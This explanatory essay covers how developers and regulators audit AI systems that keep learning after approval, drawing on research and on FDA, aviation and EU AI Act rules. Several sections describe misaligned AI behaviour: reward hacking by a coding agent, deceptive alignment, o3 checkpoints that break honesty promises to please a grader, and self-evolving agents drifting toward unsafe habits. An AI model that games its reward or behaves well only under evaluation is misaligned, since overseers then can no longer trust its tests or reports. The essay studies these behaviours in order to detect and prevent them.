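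In both cases the learning rule raised the reward, as Cursor had built it to do. Premise 3 failed because the reward wasn't the property Cursor wanted. A regret bound would not have helped, because an agent with lower regret, measured in that reward, would have made more broken calls. An auditor who read the reward code might have noticed that a whole class of failures disappeared from the data. The loophole with clarifying questions would have been harder to find by reading the code, since asking questions is often right.

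Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users provide the reward, because users trying to get work done will complain. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. This second claim repeats premise 3, which is least likely to hold for harms that come to light late, as with the service agent's data leaks. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit.

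Each repair also changes the learning rule. An overseer who had audited the original reward would need to know that Cursor's engineers had changed it, and then audit the new one. The tests before each release provide some protection, but their errors can add up over many releases.

### Measuring the regret of a language model

Some researchers have measured regret in language models directly, by giving a frozen model a repeated choice and letting it learn from the results in its context window. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, tested models of the GPT-4 generation this way. The models' external regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds in repeated games and for a large share of the loss sequences they tried, but they found simple cases in which GPT-4 failed.

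A sensible-looking rule can fail against a simple pattern. Suppose a goalkeeper always dives to the side that has received more kicks so far, and dives left when the counts are equal. A kicker who alternates sides, starting on the right, scores every time, even though always diving left would stop half the shots. The follow-the-perturbed-leader rule avoids this by adding a random amount to each count before comparing them. If the random amounts are large enough, the goalkeeper picks a side almost at random against this kicker and stops about half the shots.

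Park and colleagues connect language models to this rule mathematically, under assumptions about the training and about how people made the decisions recorded in the data. They also propose training a model directly to minimize regret. They prove that, for a very simple network with a single attention layer, this training can produce follow-the-regularized-leader, a family of rules that includes multiplicative weights.

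Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, so these measurements are mainly of historical interest. A better score on the same tests wouldn't prove that a model is a no-regret learner, because such a learner has to do well on *every* sequence of losses. The tests can only prove that a model isn't one. The researchers say they don't aim to settle whether language models are no-regret learners.

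In open-ended use, an agent has far too many possible replies to try them all. An agent that writes replies of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has $10^{500}$ of them. If it could see how every reply would have done in each round, the standard bound on its external regret over a million rounds would be about 24,000, which is still only 0.024 per round. But like the shop that posts one price, a real agent sees the result of only one choice per round, so this bound doesn't apply to it. If the replies had nothing in common and only one of them were good, a million attempts would almost certainly miss it. Language models do much better because they generalize from one reply to similar ones. To bound their regret, the overseer would need a theorem about that generalization.

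### Learning that an audit of the weights would miss

Premise 4 is that no learning happens outside the audited rule. Even if Cursor proved exactly how each update changes Composer's weights, the proof would not cover what the agent learns from its context window or from notes, if it keeps them as CodeBot does.

Pacchiardi and colleagues classify systems by where learning happens. A frozen system is CL0, and learning is CL1 in the context window, CL2 in an external store and CL3 in the system's own parameters. One agent can combine several levels, and the developer can update the store and parameters separately for each user or centrally for everyone. Even CL1 systems can become less accurate and easier to persuade to break their safety rules as a conversation gets longer.

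Language models also learn in context by a rule that nobody wrote. Park and colleagues cite work showing that transformers, the networks behind most language models, can carry out gradient descent on examples in their context. The training program's documentation describes how the weights change, but it doesn't describe the rule for learning in context, which is encoded in the weights.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) considered a more worrying version of this in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Training might produce a model that searches for plans that serve its own objective, which only has to produce well-rewarded behaviour during training. In one well-known experiment, a program rewarded for collecting a coin at the end of a game level learned to run to the right instead. The two aims led to the same behaviour until researchers moved the coin. In the extreme case, called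 deceptive alignment, a model behaves well during training and evaluation but very differently in deployment. A proof about the training program would still be correct, because it concerns reward on the training tasks and not the model's aim.

An agent can also influence the data it learns from. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike (2020) studied this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. In their simplest experiment, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting increases the reward in the current round but reduces it in the next, for example by adding 0.5 now and subtracting 1 next round. With those numbers, always cooperating yields 0.5 more per round in the long run than always defecting, but a learner that values only the current round should defect.

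The researchers found that such learners could end up cooperating under population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the weakest with copies of the strongest. Learners that had cooperated faced better conditions and earned more, so they were more likely to be copied, even though their update rule gave no weight to future rewards. Moving learners between environments removed this advantage, because each learner then faced conditions that another had created.

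An auditor who examined only the inner update rule would have correctly concluded that it does not take the future into account, but would have mispredicted the behaviour. A company adds a similar outer selection step when it chooses among checkpoints by comparing how they perform with live users. Composer's broken tool calls also show a simple way that an agent can influence its training data, since its own output determined whether an example entered the training set.

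### How values and safety can change

The forum post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, from the series on language-model agents, predicts three ways an agent's values might change after release but does not measure any of them.

- The developer loses control over what the agent generalizes from. Before release, a developer can remove training tasks that teach bad habits, but a deployed agent learns from whatever job it has. The post compares this to people whose pay depends on billable hours and who become less honest about their time.
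- The agent reflects on its goals and revises them. If helpfulness and honesty conflict, for instance, it might decide that one always takes priority. An agent with lasting memory can carry this conclusion into later sessions.
- Values spread between copies of the agent through shared memories or shared weight updates. An agent that wants influence over the future has a reason to write notes that make other copies want it too.

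Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, present experimental evidence that agents can become less safe as they learn, which they call "misevolution". They studied agents that improve themselves by changing their weights, memory, tools or workflow, and found problems in all four cases, even with what were then leading models. Some agents became less safe as they accumulated memories, and some introduced security flaws in tools that they built and reused. In one example, a customer-service agent learns from its records that refunds lead to high ratings and starts giving refunds that nobody asked for, which can happen without any change to its weights.

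When the weights do change, the effect on alignment depends on the training method. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Supervised fine-tuning caused substantial drift on alignment tests, mostly in safety and in how controllable the model was. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy with much less drift, although some models still changed on some measures. Knowing which method a developer uses therefore helps an overseer estimate how much drift to expect.

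The effect also depends on the trait. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports on models trained to prefer something, such as cheese or American options, and then given more reinforcement learning. After further training on harmless prompts, with no reward against either preference, models kept the cheese preference 90.0% to 99.7% of the time, while the pro-American preference ended between 18.8% and 89.0%. Neither preference is an invariant in the earlier sense, because nothing in the update rule preserves it, and no one could have predicted from the rule alone which would survive.

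Training may make good behaviour last longer. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model on beneficial traits, then fine-tuned it on harmful data. Compared with a version from before the reinforcement learning, the model lost 0.26 points less on three broad alignment tests and 0.07 points less on two health tests. But the comparison doesn't show whether the beneficial traits or the amount of training made the difference, so heavy reinforcement learning of any kind might have had a similar effect. Greater resistance to harmful training also doesn't guarantee that good behaviour will last.

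### Following a trait through training

If an overseer can't prove what updates preserve, the next best option may be to understand which traits the updates favour. In *How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?* (2021), Evan Hubinger proposed that developers write a *training story*. It consists of a training goal, which describes the kind of algorithm the developer wants the model to run, and a training rationale, which explains why training should produce that algorithm and not another.

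For Composer, the goal might be an agent that attempts every clear request and asks about unclear ones. The rationale might be that users reward helpful edits and penalize bad ones. Once this rationale is written down, an auditor can easily object that an agent can also avoid penalties by making no edits. A training story doesn't prove anything, but it gives an auditor specific claims to challenge.

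One rival algorithm that a training story has to rule out is *reward-seeking*, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that. A reward-seeker behaves exactly like a well-intentioned model whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants, so ordinary tests can't tell them apart. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to do it:

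1. Make two copies of the model.
2. Train one copy on invented documents according to which the grader rewards finishing the task and the company's leadership prefers honesty. Train the other copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies a task that they can finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.
4. Compare how often each copy breaks the promise. The more the result follows the grader's supposed preference, the more reward-seeking the model is.

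They put the beliefs into training documents because a model might disbelieve a strange claim in its prompt, or recognize it as a test.

The researchers applied this to checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also increasingly followed the grader's supposed style preferences, such as which quotation marks to use, though the trend varied in strength.

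These checkpoints aren't the o3 that OpenAI released, and the results don't show that a run with safety training would go the same way. But the training objective wasn't meant to make the model care about its grader, so an auditor who read just the rule could only have guessed this would happen.

A measurement at one point in training can also mislead in the other direction. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) studies a tendency to seek things that help with almost any goal, such as resources or influence. The open model OLMo-3 showed this tendency on 19 of 76 tasks (25%) before its later training stages. The number rose early in those stages but fell to 9 (about 12%) by the end. An auditor who tested a checkpoint during the rise would have reached the opposite conclusion about the training's effect from one who tested the final model.

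### Why some traits spread

A simple equation describes how training can spread traits that nobody rewarded. Let $s(x,a)$ measure how strongly response $a$ to prompt $x$ shows some trait, and let $\omega(x,a)$ be the factor by which one update multiplies the probability of that response. The average level $T$ of the trait then changes by

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive this and point out that it is the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection. The proof is short. The new average of $s$ is the old average of $\omega s$, and $\omega$ averages 1, so subtracting the old average of $s$ leaves the covariance. (If the trait is a pattern inside the network, the equation needs another term, because an update can change how strongly the same response shows it.)

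Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. Of the correct answers, 60% agree with the user's guess, and of the wrong ones, 40% do. Overall, the model agrees with the user half the time. Now suppose an update multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.2 and of each wrong answer by 0.8. Agreement rises to

$$0.5 \times 1.2 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.52,$$

although the reward depended only on correctness.

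Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt contained a hint from a user. The hints were correct between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run, and only correct answers earned a reward. They measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when a hint suggested it. The equation closely tracked the changes in this measure over 100 updates.

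But computing $\omega$ requires the updated model, so the equation alone can't forecast a change. An overseer can use it to explain a change or to check a candidate before release. To predict a change before the update, the overseer also has to know which responses the reward will favour.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt at this. Its authors predicted how behaviours would spread from two quantities: how common each behaviour was before reinforcement learning, and how much of an advantage it had under the reward. They used a similar equation for the reward $R$ itself:

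$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \kappa\eta\,\sigma_R.$$

Here $\sigma_R$ measures how much the rewards differ among a model's responses to the same prompt, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant estimated from one run. Reward rises quickly while some responses are much better than others, and stops rising when all are equally good. Across 318 runs, predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79, so the predictions account for about 62% of the variation in actual gains. They also used such predictions to design filters and reward changes that suppressed unwanted habits, such as unnecessary formatting.

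This is probably the closest that work on language models comes to predicting behaviour from a learning rule. The predictions depend on a measured starting point as well as the rule, so they combine a policy audit with a rule audit. They also cover behaviours that the researchers already knew to look for.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes the same kind of argument about motives. Training favours a way of thinking to the extent that it leads to rewarded behaviour, and how likely the model was to think that way at the start also matters. *Physics of RL* turns this into a toy model, with equations resembling replicator dynamics, in which a system either reasons about its reward or relies on task-specific skills. On one task, a specific skill can win because the system learns it quickly. With many varied tasks, practice at reasoning about reward may carry over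 between tasks, while specific skills don't. More varied training could therefore make reward-seeking more likely.

The model assumes that reward-seeking helps on average and carries over at least as well as the specific skills do. Its author warns against taking the details seriously until experiments on small language models have tested them. If the hypothesis is right, it counts against the common safety practice of adding varied training tasks to prevent a model from learning a narrow shortcut.

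In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper, whose co-authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tests the framework on several training pipelines and models. A developer who knows which pressure produces a trait can change that pressure instead of training against each symptom. Apollo used to concentrate on testing models for hidden misaligned aims, but earlier that year it had made this kind of research its priority because, according to *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), evaluations of current models can't establish what the next generation will do.

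Some evidence suggests that training runs are regular enough for this approach to work. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* reports that the main part of the weight change grows in a nearly straight line during training. Extrapolating from an early stretch of training preserved more than 96% of the final model's reasoning performance. This suggests that the kind of chaos found in games isn't inevitable in language-model training. But a small error could matter for safety, because the rare behaviours that concern an overseer may hardly affect a reasoning score.

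### Testing whole trajectories

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing the changing agent itself. They describe an agent by its *behavioural profile*, which combines its capabilities with its propensities, such as how readily it refuses a request. An auditor would find out which profiles the agent can reach and forecast which one a particular copy is heading toward.

To find the reachable profiles, the auditor runs many copies of the agent for long periods in a sandbox, a controlled environment. Some copies receive inputs the auditor has chosen, including attacks. Others interact with simulated users who react to what the agent does, and still others choose for themselves what to do next. At regular intervals the auditor pauses learning and tests each copy. The auditor then uses the records from these runs to train a *predictive monitor*, a program that forecasts an agent's future profile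 from its current state and upcoming inputs. The monitor should also report how uncertain it is and flag an agent that is becoming hard to predict. For learning in context, Bigelow and colleagues have already built a model that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence accumulates in a conversation.

The proposal doesn't require a theorem, or even an understanding of the learning rule. It also covers memories, tools and weights together, so learning outside the audited rule is less of a problem. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that shields and similar constraints transfer well to general-purpose models, because these constraints need a formal description of the task.

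Their own approach faces two obstacles. One is chaos, which would ruin long-range forecasts here as it does in games. The other is that an agent may have several *attractors*, or patterns of behaviour that it settles into and doesn't easily leave. Suppose an agent saves notes about what worked and consults them before each task. If its first few shortcuts happen to succeed, it records them, takes more shortcuts, and records further successes. A copy whose first shortcuts failed might become careful and stay that way.

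Sandbox runs can reveal a bad attractor but can't easily rule one out. If 300 independent runs all end well, an auditor can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of such histories end badly. With a million users, that still allows up to 10,000 badly behaved copies. The calculation also assumes that the simulated users resemble real ones, and an attacker can search for inputs that lead to a bad attractor.

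Realistic histories are also hard to produce. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that an agent may carry months of memories in which later events depend on earlier ones, and that an auditor can hardly recreate these before release. The problem is smaller if the agent stores what it learns as readable text and can change only to a limited extent from the version the auditor tested.

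Cursor avoids part of this difficulty by updating one shared model, so there is only one sequence of weights to follow. The company can also test each version before release. But Cursor is also exploring versions for particular organizations, and each of those would have its own sequence of weights.

Pacchiardi and colleagues respond to the obstacles by asking developers to design agents that are easier to forecast. Contractive updates would make copies that have diverged more alike. A developer could also stop an agent from learning beyond the period for which forecasts are reliable, or pause and reverse its learning when a monitor can no longer track it. They admit that it may be impossible to build such agents for general-purpose use, and that developers would adopt these measures voluntarily.

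All of these measures constrain the learning rule. A test of trajectories can be informative only if behaviour can't change too much between tests, and the overseer has to get that assurance from the rule or from a program that can halt it.

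## How regulators and auditors treat systems that change after approval

When a product can change after approval, regulators of aircraft and medical devices can approve one frozen version, approve a plan for changing it, or keep checking its results while people use it. Approving a frozen version is a kind of policy audit, approving a plan is close to a rule audit, and checking results is a transcript audit. Most arrangements in use combine these approaches.

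### Frozen versions in aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes learned AI, which finishes learning before it enters service, from learning AI, which keeps adapting in operation. It treats them as separate safety problems because engineers can test learned AI in the form in which it will fly. The roadmap is a plan for developing safety methods and doesn't set approval requirements.

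The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has been more restrictive. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that developers train offline and freeze before approval, and it excludes models that keep learning in operation. Manufacturers can still use data from operation to improve a model. If a program recognises runways from camera images, for example, the manufacturer can collect images from flights, train a new version on the ground and submit that version for approval.

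When a version is frozen, its learning rule is to change nothing. The regulator still relies on premise 1, because the installed software must be the approved software, and on premise 4, because nothing else in the system may learn. Premise 2 becomes the ordinary question of whether the test conditions resemble those in service. Premise 3 is easier to satisfy than with a regret bound, because testers can directly measure what they care about, such as how often the program misses a runway.

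### Change plans for medical devices

In April 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper on medical software that uses machine learning. The devices the FDA had authorised until then typically had "locked" algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input. Manufacturers generally need a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so frequent retraining was impractical. The FDA proposed in the paper to review planned changes in advance, and Congress wrote this idea into law in December 2022.

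FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts of such a plan:

1. The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and how the device should perform after it.
2. The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It includes the criteria that each new version has to meet.
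3. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer must follow a plan once FDA has authorised it. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell, and FDA can have it seized.

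Suppose a program looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Under a suitable plan, its manufacturer could retrain it on more X-rays to make it more accurate, adapt it to another company's X-ray machines, or tune it for a group of patients who were rare in the original data. The manufacturer couldn't use the plan to make the program look for broken ribs instead, because every change must stay within the device's intended use. FDA also recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission.

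This arrangement relies on all four premises: the manufacturer follows the protocol, the test data resembles future patients, the criteria capture what matters for safety, and nothing changes outside the plan. But the premises matter less than in a pure rule audit, because every new version has to pass a test before release. FDA reviews the evidence for the original version, and the manufacturer tests the later ones. FDA does not intend to re-review changes that followed the plan.

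Repeated approvals sometimes allow a device's performance to decline gradually. A plan can prevent this by setting a fixed minimum, such as 85% sensitivity. US law provides another reference point for the many devices that reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version FDA authorised before those changes. But once FDA clears a changed version in a later submission, that version can also serve as a reference, so the standard can still change.

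The guidance also covers devices that update themselves automatically. FDA says it will consider plans for these devices and suggests that manufacturers define boundaries for the updates. These boundaries would be invariants in the earlier sense. FDA also recommends that the plan state whether all copies of a device will change together or each hospital's copy will adapt to local conditions.

It is unclear whether FDA has authorised a continuously learning device. Healthcare Dive reported that all AI devices on the market were locked when FDA finalised the guidance in December 2024. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* examined 34 radiology devices with such plans, using data up to April 2026. Their public summaries mostly described retraining, wider compatibility and algorithm improvements. None mentioned continuous performance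 monitoring or a level of drift that would trigger retraining. These devices therefore probably don't learn continuously, although a public summary can leave out parts of a plan.

Few manufacturers use the plans. Only 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one, according to research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues described in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Public documents for 72% of the plans covered all of the elements the researchers looked for. Experience with the plans so far also comes from fairly narrow software. By June 2026, FDA had apparently not authorised any device based on generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. In August, FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to evaluate such devices before release and monitor them afterwards.

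### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also allows planned changes. The provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, has to complete a *conformity assessment* before releasing it, which establishes that the system meets the Act's requirements. Three provisions cover later changes to the system.

Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a *substantial modification* as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain the technical measures that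 keep the system compliant as it changes, so it would be a natural place for a provider to present a proven invariant.

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate the risk of feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible. Suppose a hiring tool recommends mostly graduates of a few universities and then learns from data on successful employees. Few other people get hired, so the new data appears to support those recommendations. The requirement applies to the learning process itself, and a test of the tool on its first day could miss the problem.

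Like FDA's plans, the exemption relies on all four premises. But it may provide less outside scrutiny, because providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves for most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act. They also have to monitor the system's performance after release, so they still test some results directly.

Under the Act as adopted, these rules apply to listed uses such as hiring from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

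### Monitoring instead of one-time approval

Boris Babic, Sara Gerke, Theodoros Evgeniou and Glenn Cohen (2019) responded to the FDA's discussion paper in *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine*, arguing that regulators should put less effort into planning for future changes to an algorithm and more into continuously monitoring its risks. A plan can only cover changes that someone foresaw. Even a locked algorithm needs monitoring, because it can become unsafe when patients or medical practice change.

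Monitoring depends much less on premises 1 and 4. If a device starts missing tumours, the misses show up in its results whether the cause is a documented update, a hidden one or a new kind of scanner. The proposed audits of sellers' price logs have the same advantage. But monitoring still requires premise 3, because someone has to measure the right outcome, and it can't show that good results will continue.

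Detecting a problem also takes time. Suppose a device's error rate rises from 5% to 7%. An overseer would usually need to check about 1,000 cases to notice, and the device would have made about 20 additional errors by then. A hospital with 50 cases a month would take 20 months to reach 1,000 cases. Hospitals can detect the problem sooner by pooling their data, but only if their devices are still the same. When each copy adapts locally, an overseer may learn little about one hospital's device from another hospital's results.

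Monitoring works best when individual errors are minor, frequent and quickly discovered, but some outcomes are too serious to wait for. An aviation regulator, for example, can't wait for crashes to find out that a landing program has got worse.

### Hosted models that change without notice

Approving a frozen version works only if users get that version. Most users of large language models can't check this, because they send requests to a named model through an interface (an API) and the model runs on someone else's computers.

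Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined whether an outsider could connect a published safety evaluation to the model that answers users' requests. They define a *silent update* as a change that materially affects users but that the provider doesn't publicly disclose. The change can be to the model's weights, the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model), a safety filter, or the program that decides which model handles a request.

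They scored nine companies that offer their own models and seven that host models from others. For the nine model providers, they used 29 questions about public documents, terms of service and what an ordinary customer can see through the API. The average score was 16.4 points out of a possible 37, ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. These were some of the results:

| What the provider offers | Providers, out of 9 |
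|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical results of safety evaluations | 7 |
| Documentation of names that stay fixed to one version | 5 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact version users can call | 1 |
| A way for outsiders to verify that the evaluated model is the one answering | 0 |
| Terms that allow independent benchmarking | 3 |

Anthropic was the only provider that named the exact version, but some of its reported results came from other internal versions. A model name can also be misleading. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" stayed available for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.

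The study measures disclosure, not how often providers silently change their models. One researcher did the scoring, and the other checked whether the evidence supported it. The zero in the table still matters for premise 1, because an evaluation may be accurate and a provider may serve exactly the model it evaluated, but outsiders have to take the provider's word for it.

The hosting company Replicate identifies each version of a model by a hash, a short code computed from its contents, so an evaluator who records the hash can later check whether the same version is still in use. Providers of closed models could offer something similar, although a hash of the weights alone wouldn't reveal a change to the safety filter.

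Abraham and Bucknall propose that three kinds of change should trigger new duties. A large change in capabilities or refusals would require a full re-evaluation. A measurable drift in answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation. A change to a component such as the system prompt, a filter or the available tools would have to be logged and disclosed. The component rule addresses premise 4 because it covers changes that an audit of the weights would miss. The other two rules depend on the chosen tests, and Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that a provider could keep its results on those tests stable while its model changed in other ways.

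### How quickly an audit can expire

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports on a fairness audit run in September 2025 and repeated in September and October 2026. Language models read a startup pitch and a short profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The profiles varied the founder's gender, origin and university. Each run tested 216 different profiles 25 times each, which took 5,400 requests. The whole study used 248,400 requests.

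A year after the first audit, two of its four models had been retired and a third was no longer available through the same service. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its original dated name. The table shows some of GPT-4.1's biases as effect sizes (differences in the average investment divided by the standard deviation).

| Comparison | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
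|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university vs. less prestigious one | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| French name vs. white American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese university vs. US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| Woman vs. man | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

The nine effects that Facchini measured changed significantly as a group over the year (p = 0.005), although the prompts were identical. But the study used only 36 founder names, and no single effect changed significantly after correcting for this small sample and the number of comparisons. The records from 2025 also don't show which model answered. The study is therefore good evidence that the overall pattern changed, but not that any particular bias did, and it can't identify the cause.

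Ordinary variation between runs may explain part of the change. GPT-4.1's preference for elite universities hardly changed in the five weeks between the last two audits, which suggests its results are fairly stable. But the same preference in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 over those five weeks, and its name didn't change either. Facchini repeated each model's audit only once, which isn't enough to establish how much variation is normal.

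The preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 runs with the original pitch, across five providers. In a further test with six models and six pitches, it was statistically significant in 33 of 36 combinations. Facchini therefore suggests auditing whole classes of models, because a bias they share may survive when a provider replaces one of them. Such an audit would help an overseer predict the direction of a bias, but its size and form could still change.

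Among the startups that received money, for example, DeepSeek's older model gave founders from elite universities about €30,400 more on average than other founders, and its successor gave them only €9,400 more. But the gap in the chance of receiving any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An overseer who looked only at the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

Users often get little warning of such replacements. Providers promised anywhere from no notice to six months. In both cases where Facchini could compare the promise with what happened, the provider promised six months and gave three. New York City, by contrast, lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. Facchini proposes that a change to the model should trigger a new audit, and that every answer should include the model version that produced it. For hosted models, this seems better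 than a fixed schedule, which can waste audits on unchanged models and be too slow to catch changes. However, audits triggered by changes work only if providers report those changes.

### Rules for models that learn from each user

Providers can at least test a new version before they release it to everyone. This becomes much harder if each user's copy learns separately. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) considers how this would affect regulation and points out that there could be at least as many models as users.

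Some laws, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, use the computing power spent on training to decide which models need special rules. Training compute is a less reliable guide to capability if a model keeps learning from its users. An audit before release also becomes less informative, because the model can gain skills afterward. For example, a university laboratory might unintentionally teach its copy of a model skills that would help someone build a biological weapon.

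Responsibility is also harder to assign when a system changes after approval. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that takes effective precautions against racial discrimination. Another company adapts the model for insurance, and an insurance agent's everyday use then unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The insurance agent who caused the change may know little about AI, and the developer who has the expertise no longer controls the model. Regulating the developer's general safety practices doesn't fully solve this problem, because the model learns to discriminate after the developer has finished its work.

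Regulators could monitor every copy, but this could expose what people use their AI systems for. They could also regulate how developers allow their models to change, which would amount to a rule audit and leave users more privacy. Limits on change would be easiest to enforce while copies run on the developer's computers. If people run copies on their own machines, they may be able to remove the limits, and premise 1 fails.

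Wilf-Townsend stresses that these predictions are speculative, because no company had released a general-purpose model that learned from everyday use as people do. But the problem of many diverging copies can already arise when agents have separate memory files.

### The case for freezing and re-auditing

An overseer could avoid many of these difficulties by requiring developers to freeze each version, train its successor separately and audit the successor before release. The agent would still improve over time, but only through audited releases.

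The best argument for freezing a system is that evidence accumulates, because every test and every month of use provides information about the same policy. If 100 hospitals use one frozen version, a failure at one is evidence of a risk at the others, and the manufacturer can reproduce the failure and study it. The overseer doesn't need to prove anything about how the system learns, and if a new version turns out badly, the manufacturer can restore the old one. Learning can also do more harm than good when conditions shift, as it did in the simulation by Feng and colleagues, where unchanging software beat their strictest approval policy.

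To keep an agent based on a language model fixed after approval, the developer has to freeze the system prompt, tools and filters as well as the weights, and either freeze the memory files or clear them regularly. The agent can still learn within a session, so tests have to include long conversations. A customer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can enforce all this because it decides when the model changes, but one that depends on a hosted model can't enforce any of it.

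The main drawback of freezing a device between approvals is that updates are delayed. Suppose a frozen device loses half a percentage point of sensitivity each month as hospitals buy new scanners, and retraining restores it. Its sensitivity would average 3 points below its best with one approved update a year, and 0.25 points below with monthly updates under a change plan. Among 10,000 ill patients a year, the device would miss about 275 more on the yearly schedule.

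If the decline were ten times slower, the yearly schedule would cause only about 28 more missed patients. A single bad update that lowered sensitivity by 4 points for one month would cause about 33, enough to cancel the benefit of updating more often. Freezing is therefore most attractive when conditions change slowly compared with the time an audit takes. It is also attractive when a bad update could do much more harm than a few months of gradual decline.

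Conditions can also change because someone is trying to defeat the system. Once attackers find a prompt that gets past a frozen agent's safeguards, that prompt keeps working until the developer releases a new version. Users may be safer with a quick, less thoroughly tested fix than with one that has to wait for a full audit. A regulator can prepare by approving a narrow set of emergency changes in advance, such as blocking a type of request or switching off a tool.
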